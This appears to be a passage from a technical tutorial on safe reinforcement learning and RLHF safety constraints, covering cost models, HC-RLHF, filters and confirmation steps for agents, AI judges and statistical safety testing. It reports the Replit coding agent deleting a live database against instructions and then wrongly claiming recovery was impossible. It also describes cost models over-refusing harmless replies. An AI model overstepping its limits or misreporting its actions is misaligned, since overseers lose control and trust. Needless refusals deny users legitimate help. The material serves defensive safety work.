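This constraint measures only improvements, without subtracting any deterioration. Suppose every reply from the starting model has a cost of 0, and the new model lowers the cost of half the replies to −30 but raises the cost of the other half to 5. With equal weights, the improvement is 15, so the new model passes even though its worst half got worse. If the weights cover only the worst half, the improvement is 0 and the model fails. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk falls by at least κ if no part of the distribution gets worse. If some part does, the guaranteed reduction shrinks by the weighted amount of the deterioration.

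The experiments also support giving more weight to the worst replies. With weights based on CVaR, the cost model classified 97% of replies as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for equal weights. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, but some milder weightings reached 96% without a clear loss of helpfulness.

Among other successors, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier method to models that handle images as well as text. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, criticises multiplier methods for oscillating and satisfying constraints poorly, and instead maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes its reply. A hospital that buys a finished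 chatbot might find this last approach the most practical because it needs no retraining.

### A cost model that reacts to alarming words

All these methods depend on the cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model responds to alarming words more than to meaning. In one example, a user asks how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the cost model rated as unsafe a reply that suggested calling a locksmith or waiting.

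Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can make a cost model rate safe replies as unsafe. When people compare two harmless replies, they must still mark one as worse, and training raises its estimated cost. Five replies to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe reply's cost over the limit. Li and colleagues found the opposite error in robot tasks, where a Bradley-Terry model underestimated the cost of the worst runs. A single cost model could make both errors, scoring mild replies too high and disastrous ones too low.

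Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement cost model on 2,500 replies labelled safe or unsafe, without using comparisons. They then used both cost models to screen Safe RLHF's replies to 1,000 prompts, and human experts reviewed the replies that passed.

| Cost model | Replies passed as safe | Safe according to experts | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
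| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The older model blocked at least 628 safe replies. With either model, about 9% of the replies that passed were unsafe, but the replacement passed far more replies and so let through nine times as many unsafe ones. The replacement is a much better guide for training because it leaves the chatbot with replies it can give, but it would miss too many unsafe replies to be the last check before a patient reads a reply.

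They also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty λ that applies only when average cost is over the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most R/λ. With rewards up to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.1, λ must be at least 100. Despite the word "certifiable" in the title, the guarantee covers only average cost and assumes that training finds the best policy. In practice, they chose a moderate λ by experiment.

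People compared the new model's replies with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts and judged the new model's less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. This is a clear improvement, but much smaller than one might expect from the difference between the cost models.

### A training method that may return no model

Dai and colleagues gave no guarantee that the trained model would meet even the limit on average cost. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three stages:

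1. **Split the data.** Set aside some of the prompts for a safety test.
2. **Train a candidate on the rest.** Use a stricter limit than the real one, by adding a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs to their average. This makes the candidate more likely to pass the test.
3. **Test the candidate.** Have it answer the prompts that were set aside, and score the replies with the cost model. Return the candidate only if

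mean cost + t × s/√m ≤ limit.

Here m is the number of test replies, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the designers can keep their old model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the mean cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 4 and the permitted chance of error δ is 10%. With 1,000 test replies, the left-hand side is −0.34 and the candidate passes. With 50 replies, it is 0.23 and the same candidate fails, because the estimate is too uncertain.

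Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model whose average cost is over the limit is at most δ. This bound covers every run of the procedure, and a run that returns no model counts as safe. If 100 hospitals used the procedure with δ = 10% and 80 of them got no model, up to 10 of the other 20 could have an unsafe model without contradicting the theorem. A hospital that kept retraining and retesting on the same prompts until a model passed would lose the guarantee.

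The theorem also makes several assumptions:

- The test replies are independent, and there are enough of them for their mean to be roughly normally distributed.
- Users send the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase their requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee.
- The learned cost is the right thing to limit. If the cost model overlooks a type of harm, so does the test.

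The last assumption is the most doubtful because HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Comparisons can't locate the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the human data gives no reason to think that a limit of 0 matches what people would accept. A hospital could fix this by adding safety labels, or by testing on labels directly.

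In 30 trials with a small language model and δ = 10%, every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been only 4%. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF's models exceeded the two strictest limits, while HC-RLHF's met all five, but the researchers ran only one trial at each limit.

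### Checking what a software agent does

Dai and colleagues trained their model only on single replies. The paperwork agent may take 200 actions to complete a task, and a harmless-looking action near the start can cause the damage at the end. Judging its final message isn't enough, because the message may be polite and accurate even when the agent has ordered linen for the wrong hospital.

The agent does have one advantage over the cart, because every action passes through software that can inspect it first. A shield for the cart has to predict how visitors will move, while a filter for the agent can read the exact recipient of an email or the exact amount of an order. A fixed rule can then block any email that would send a patient's number outside the hospital.

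Limits on single actions are easy to write but can miss harm that builds up over many actions. With a cap of £500 per order, the agent could still place ten orders of £499 in a morning. The hospital also needs a cap on total spending, and the filter should check each order against the amount left.

Instructions to an agent can't replace a filter. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database even though he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a new feature can't access live data, whatever it decides to do. Lemkin restored the database, although the agent had told him that this was impossible. Designers should therefore determine in advance which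 actions are reversible rather than rely on the agent's account.

The hospital could sort the paperwork agent's actions into three groups:

| Kind of action | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading the delivery schedule | Access rights and a log |
| Reversible | Editing the schedule | Fixed rules and a saved copy of the old version |
| Hard to reverse | Paying a supplier, deleting records | Fixed rules, then confirmation by a person |

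If the agent takes 100,000 actions a year and asks for confirmation of the 2% that are hard to reverse, staff would face 2,000 requests, five times the 400 they can answer. Staff could approve related orders in groups of ten, which would reduce this to 200. The hospital could also delay outgoing emails by half an hour so that staff have time to cancel them. Each request should show the action's actual effect, such as "delete 1,200 delivery records", because a person who sees only the agent's summary can't catch an error in it. If almost every request is harmless, people will start to approve them without reading.

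For actions that no fixed rule covers, the hospital could train a classifier to block those that look harmful. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 actions are harmful, and the classifier blocks 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It would miss 10 harmful actions and block 90, along with 999 harmless ones. Only about 1 block in 12 would be justified, and staff couldn't review all 1,089. To keep total blocks under 400, the classifier would have to block no more than about 0.3% of harmless actions. Accuracy would be a misleading measure, since a classifier that never blocked anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

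The safest place to train the agent is a sandbox, a copy of the hospital's systems with invented patients, simulated suppliers and no connection to the outside world. There the agent can make mistakes as freely as a chatbot can, even deleting the database, and the designers can let a harmful action run to see what follows. But if a simulated supplier never ships anything, the agent may learn that repeating a failed order is harmless, and on the real system the hospital would then receive duplicate deliveries of linen. The filters and confirmations should therefore stay in place when the agent leaves the sandbox.

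### Can AI judges replace human answers?

Labelling the replies in the BeaverTails dataset for safety would take people about 5,600 hours at one minute per reply. A language model can label the same replies in far less time and check an agent's proposed actions at any hour. If AI judgements were as good as people's, the shortage of human feedback would no longer be a constraint.

Dai and colleagues had both people and the language model GPT-4 compare their final model with Alpaca-7B, and the two kinds of judges agreed on which model was better and roughly by how much. The ratings imply that people would prefer the final model's reply 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness, while GPT-4 would prefer it 80% and 82% of the time, respectively.

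Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers agreed on 82% of safety labels but only 61% of harmlessness comparisons. An AI judge that matched a typical person's comparisons 65% of the time would agree with that person about as often as another person would.

AI judges are less dependable at estimating what share of replies are safe. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the cost model rated 91% of Alpaca-7B's replies safe after Safe RLHF training, while GPT-4 rated only 51% safe. The two judged replies to different prompts, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But in the table of cost models above, both judges rated the same 1,000 replies, and one rated more than eight times as many safe as the other.

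Different judges can also rank the same models differently on safety. The cost model classified 88% of replies as safe for one version of the method that constrains the whole cost distribution, against 93% for Safe RLHF. On a separate set of harmful prompts, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred that version's replies 40% of the time and Safe RLHF's 32%. The results varied a lot between training runs, so neither ranking is certain.

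Safety ratings are least informative when they come from the model that supplied the training signal. The cost model rated 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's replies safe, but training had pushed the replies towards what that model scored as safe. GPT-4, which had no part in the training, rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29. GPT-4's ratings are better evidence of an improvement, but they suggest a smaller one.

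Collecting more answers from an AI judge reduces random error but not consistent bias, as in Shi and colleagues' analysis of people who share a blind spot. If the judge doesn't recognise that a reply about medicine doses is dangerous for children, more of its answers won't reveal the problem.

A few human answers can measure such a bias. Suppose an AI judge reviews 10,000 of the chatbot's replies and flags 1,000 as unsafe. Staff use 200 of their 400 answers to check flagged replies and find that half are unsafe. They use the other 200 to check replies the judge passed and find 4 unsafe ones, or 2%. The estimated number of unsafe replies is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 9,000 = 680, compared with the judge's 1,000. The judge passed about 180 of those 680, but because staff found only 4 such replies, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 450.

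## Checking whether the trained agent is safe

Once the cart has a trained policy, the hospital has to decide whether to let it work on the wards every day. A dangerous cart can look safe if the hospital measures the wrong thing or watches too few runs.

### What to measure

Imagine that two teams each train a cart for 20,000 runs, with a budget of 0.1 scuffs per run.

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
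|---|---|---|
| Scuffs per run, last 1,000 runs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scuffs over all 20,000 runs | 9,000 | 1,900 |
| Scuffs in the worst of the last 1,000 runs | 1 | 40 |
| Unsafe runs among the last 50, according to the cost model | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe runs among the last 50, according to staff | 1 | 8 |
| Times the shield steps in, per run | 0 | 12 |
| Hours of staff time | 7 | 120 |

The carts look equally safe in the first row, but the other rows show different problems. Team A's cart caused 7,000 more scuffs during training than the budget allowed. Team B's cart did little damage in training, but one of its last runs went badly wrong, and its cost model misses most of what staff consider unsafe. Its policy may also be dangerous without the shield, which the team could check by switching the shield off in a simulator.

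Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measure harm during training by averaging

max(cost − d, 0) / d

over the whole of training, where d is the budget. A value of 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the budget. Safe periods cannot cancel out unsafe ones, because the excess is never negative. On a task in which a simulated humanoid had to keep to a speed limit, all four methods they compared finished within budget, but three had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, overshot by more than the whole budget on average. Across the full study, P3O earned the highest reward of any safe method more often than its rivals did, so a ranking by final results would hide the harm it caused along the way.

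This measure starts from average costs, so it can't reveal a single terrible run. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also reports the probability that a run is safe. It averages reward and cost over the last 50 training runs, which is too few to show rare harm. An accident that happens once in 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of not appearing in 50.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a cart fails with probability p on each run, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

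p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on medical trials, derives the exact formula. The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The cart trained for 20,000 runs. Even if one policy had driven all of them without a collision, that would not be enough to show a collision rate below 1 in 10,000 runs. Showing that takes about 30,000 clean runs, or 500 hours at a minute each. Showing that the cart meets the hospital's earlier target of 1 in 200,000 would take 10,000 hours.

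To pass such a test reliably, the cart has to be much safer than the target. A cart that averages one collision in 10,000 runs has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without one. At an average of one collision in 100,000 runs, the chance is 74%. A test that allows one collision needs about 47,000 runs. The hospital must choose the rule in advance, because if it restarted the count after every collision, almost any cart would eventually pass.

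*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thorough the search for harm was whenever a study reports none. If the cart's sensors detect only 60% of contacts, 30,000 runs without a recorded contact support, at best, a claim that the true contact rate is no higher than 1 in 6,000 runs.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose the cart makes 1,000 runs a day for 30 days, and the danger depends entirely on something that changes daily, such as whether the floor is wet. The hospital then has only 30 independent observations, and as many as 1 day in 10 could still be dangerous.

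### When the bound no longer applies

The 3/n rule applies to a single policy in a single set of conditions. The hospital can't pool the cart's training runs because each update changed the policy. It should freeze the policy before testing and restart the count after any later update, even one meant to fix a fault.

The small size of an update isn't enough evidence that the new policy is safe. If the new policy would behave differently from the old one in at most 1 run in 1,000, its failure rate can be at most 1 in 1,000 higher. That possible increase is ten times the failure rate the hospital wants to rule out.

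The bound also stops holding when the ward changes. Kazantzidis and colleagues altered their racing game after training. Widening the road made little difference, but when they narrowed it, a car trained on preferences without reasons could no longer stay on it. Adding beds to a corridor would likewise narrow the cart's path. Changes in visiting hours, staffing and equipment could matter too, so the hospital should test the cart under these different conditions and keep counting incidents after it enters service.

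### Looking for failures on purpose

Most ordinary runs contain nothing dangerous, so testers can learn more by creating danger, in a simulator or with foam dummies. A search program can vary where a dummy steps out, how heavy the cart's load is and how wet the floor is. It keeps the conditions in which the cart came closest to a collision and varies those further. This can expose a fault far sooner than ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often the fault would matter, because the program selects unusually hard conditions. Even if the search finds nothing, there may be faults it missed.

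Importance sampling makes deliberately difficult tests usable for estimating a rate. Testers make a dangerous situation more common than it really is, then give each result a weight equal to

probability of the situation in real life / probability of the situation in the test.

Suppose a visitor steps out of a doorway just ahead of the cart in 1 run in 1,000, and the cart hits the visitor in a tenth of those cases. Its collision rate is then 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 ordinary runs would probably show no collision. If testers instead send out a dummy in half of 1,000 runs, they can expect about 50 collisions. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is

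50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 1 in 10,000.

The random error is about 14%. Ordinary runs would need to number about 500,000 to give the same precision.

If the designers fix the fault and 500 more staged encounters produce no collision, then the cart hits at most 0.6% of visitors who step out, by the 3/n rule. A visitor steps out in 1 run in 1,000, so collisions from this cause occur in at most 6 runs in a million. Establishing the same limit with ordinary runs would take about 500,000 of them without such a collision.

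The result covers only visitors who step out of doorways and move like the dummy. It also depends on the figure of 1 in 1,000 for how often visitors step out. If they step out three times as often, the true collision rate is three times as high. The hospital can check the figure safely by watching porters push ordinary carts.

### Judging a new policy from old runs

The hospital may want to know whether a bolder policy is safe before the cart tries it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to calculate a lower bound on a new policy's expected return from recordings of other policies. Each recorded run receives the weight

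w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. Runs that the new policy would produce more often therefore count for more.

At the same doorway, suppose the old policy slows down 90% of the time and keeps its speed 10% of the time. In 1,000 recorded runs, the cart kept its speed 100 times and brushed against someone in two of them. It never touched anyone after slowing down. A new policy that kept its speed half the time would give the fast runs a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the slow runs a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If each safe run scores 1 and each unsafe run scores 0, the new policy's estimated share of safe runs is

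(98 × 5 + 900 × 0.56) / 1,000 ≈ 99%.

The table adds a 95% lower bound from Student's t-distribution.

| Policy | Keeps its speed | Estimated share of safe runs | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Slightly bolder | 20% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Much bolder | 50% | 99.0% | 92.1% |

If the hospital requires at least 95% of runs to be free of such contact, the slightly bolder policy passes and the much bolder one fails. The much bolder policy might still meet the requirement, but the old recordings contain too few fast runs to show it.

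*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same three researchers, turned this into a training method. Like HC-RLHF, the later method for language models, it approves a policy only if it passes a test on held-out data. The method uses a fifth of the recordings to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. Testing two candidates on the same data could double the chance of approving a bad one, and testing thousands would raise it much further.

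Thomas and colleagues compared three kinds of lower bound. The strictest makes no assumption about how the weighted results are distributed. The t-test assumes their average is roughly normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the strict bound needed 900 runs to approve a better policy, or 400 with a precaution against overfitting. With the bootstrap and repeated small improvements, as few as 50 runs were enough. The methods wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the permitted 5%.

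These results concern expected return, and every run provides information about it. The two less demanding bounds, the t-test and the bootstrap, don't work for rare failures. If 1,000 test runs of the same policy contain no collision, every score is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so both give a lower bound of 100% safe. A cart that collides once in 10,000 runs would get this result about 90% of the time. The strict bound avoids this error, but by its formula the hospital would need about 86,000 collision-free runs to support a collision rate of at most 1 in 10,000, nearly three times as many as under the 3/n rule.

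Long runs can also make the estimate unreliable. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 200 recorded actions, the run's weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, and a handful of such runs can determine the whole estimate. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) also warns of high variance when the old policy rarely took the recorded actions. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) uses a learned model of the environment to get approximate bounds from less data, but those bounds depend on the model's accuracy.

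When the old policy never took an action that the new one would take, the estimate comes out too low. This makes the new policy look less safe than it is if the hospital estimates the share of safe runs, but safer than it is if the hospital estimates expected harm. The hospital should therefore estimate the share of safe runs, as in the example.

The permitted error, δ, also applies to each round of improvement separately. The original paper gave a bound of 2δ on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”*. Ten rounds at 5% could therefore carry a total risk of up to 50%, and keeping the total to 5% would require 0.5% per round.

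### What the benchmarks test

Most of the evidence for the methods in earlier sections comes from simulated benchmarks. Safety Gymnasium, whose robots navigate among hazards or run under a speed limit, is the most widely used. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) also uses the driving simulator MetaDrive and Bullet Safety Gym, which has similar tasks to Safety Gymnasium but shorter runs. Kushwaha and colleagues point to AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife, which instead test whether an agent copes with a badly specified goal and avoids side effects.

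*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) adds practical planning problems from operations research. Earlier benchmarks in that field handled constraint violations by ending the run or reducing the reward. SafeOR-Gym also reports an explicit cost for violations, so testers can see progress and harm separately.

Safety Gymnasium and CRAX compute the cost at every step with a short formula that uses exact information from the simulator. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit, or grow as it moves deeper into a hazard. These tasks are a fair test of whether an algorithm can keep a known, frequent cost within a set limit, but they provide much less evidence about rare catastrophes. With the usual limit of 25 and a cost of 1 per contact, a robot that touched hazards 24 times in every run would count as safe. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy on 128 runs, and by the 3/n rule even 128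 perfect runs would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 2.3%.

Some cost limits are so loose that an agent can meet them without being trained to. On two of the eight easiest tasks in CRAX, an agent trained without regard to cost finished within the limit. Li and colleagues set a separate limit for each task because a single limit can be trivial on an easy task and impossible on a hard one. Every comparison should include an agent trained without the constraint, because if that agent also stays within the limit, the task can't show that a method makes agents safer.

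Chance and tuning also affect the rankings. Tomilin and colleagues repeated training from different random starting points, known as seeds. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three seeds happened to give similar scores, which made the result look more certain than it did after 20. Tuning also mattered on a box-pushing task, where changing a general setting that limits the size of each policy update raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. They then overtook the previous leader, although the way they handled safety had not changed.

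CRAX speeds up such checks by running thousands of simulations in parallel. Its full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the same evaluation would have taken nearly a year with Safety Gymnasium. But running more simulations can't correct a cost formula that leaves out what matters on a hospital ward.

### Simulated annotators and real people

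The "human" answers in these experiments usually come from a program too. Li and colleagues used a script that computed its answers from the true cost, and they describe this as standard practice because questioning people throughout training would be too expensive. Such a program never gets tired, overlooks a collision or changes its standard. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can recover a known formula, not whether it can learn an unwritten standard, which is what the hospital needs.

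Kazantzidis and colleagues used real people partly because a program could not have answered their questions. The questions were about scenes imagined by a world model, and the racing game's reward formula applies only to the real game. Programmed annotators would be more informative if they skipped unclear scenes and took much longer over some answers than others, as these people did, and if they made more mistakes in confusing scenes.

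Real answers also need checking. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained several reward models on answers they knew to be correct and flagged new answers that differed from the models' predictions. In a preliminary test, this easily caught obvious mistakes. A hospital could ask a nurse to look again at flagged answers, though the nurse's original answer may be correct.

Studies with real people or hardware have exposed problems that simulations leave out, such as the contractors' own falls in the experiment by Rahtz and colleagues and the delayed interventions in *Q-OIL*. But these studies are small, often with one or two labellers or a few dozen test runs, so they can show that an assumption fails but not how rare a catastrophe is. The hospital needs a trial with its own staff, followed by staged tests of each danger it can identify.

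### Warning signs and likely causes

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The final cost is within budget, but total harm in training is far above it | The method corrects violations only after they happen |
| The average is within budget, but the worst runs are many times over it | The constraint limits only the average, and harm is concentrated in a few runs |
| The learned cost is steady while contacts or complaints rise | The cost model underestimates harm in the runs the policy now favours |
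| The shield steps in more often as training goes on | The agent has no reason to stop proposing blocked actions, or it has reached places where the shield is too cautious |
| The shield rarely steps in, but accidents still happen | The shield's model or the sensors miss the danger |
| Tests show no failures and almost no near-misses | The test routes are too easy, or the sensors miss contacts |
| An agent trained without the constraint also passes | The limit is too loose |
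| Results change greatly from one seed to another | Training is unstable, or there are too few seeds to compare methods |
| A few old runs determine the estimate for a new policy | The new policy differs too much from the one that produced the recordings |
| Incidents begin soon after an update or a change on the ward | The earlier tests no longer apply |
| Staff approve almost every request within a second or two | There are too many requests, and staff have stopped reading them |
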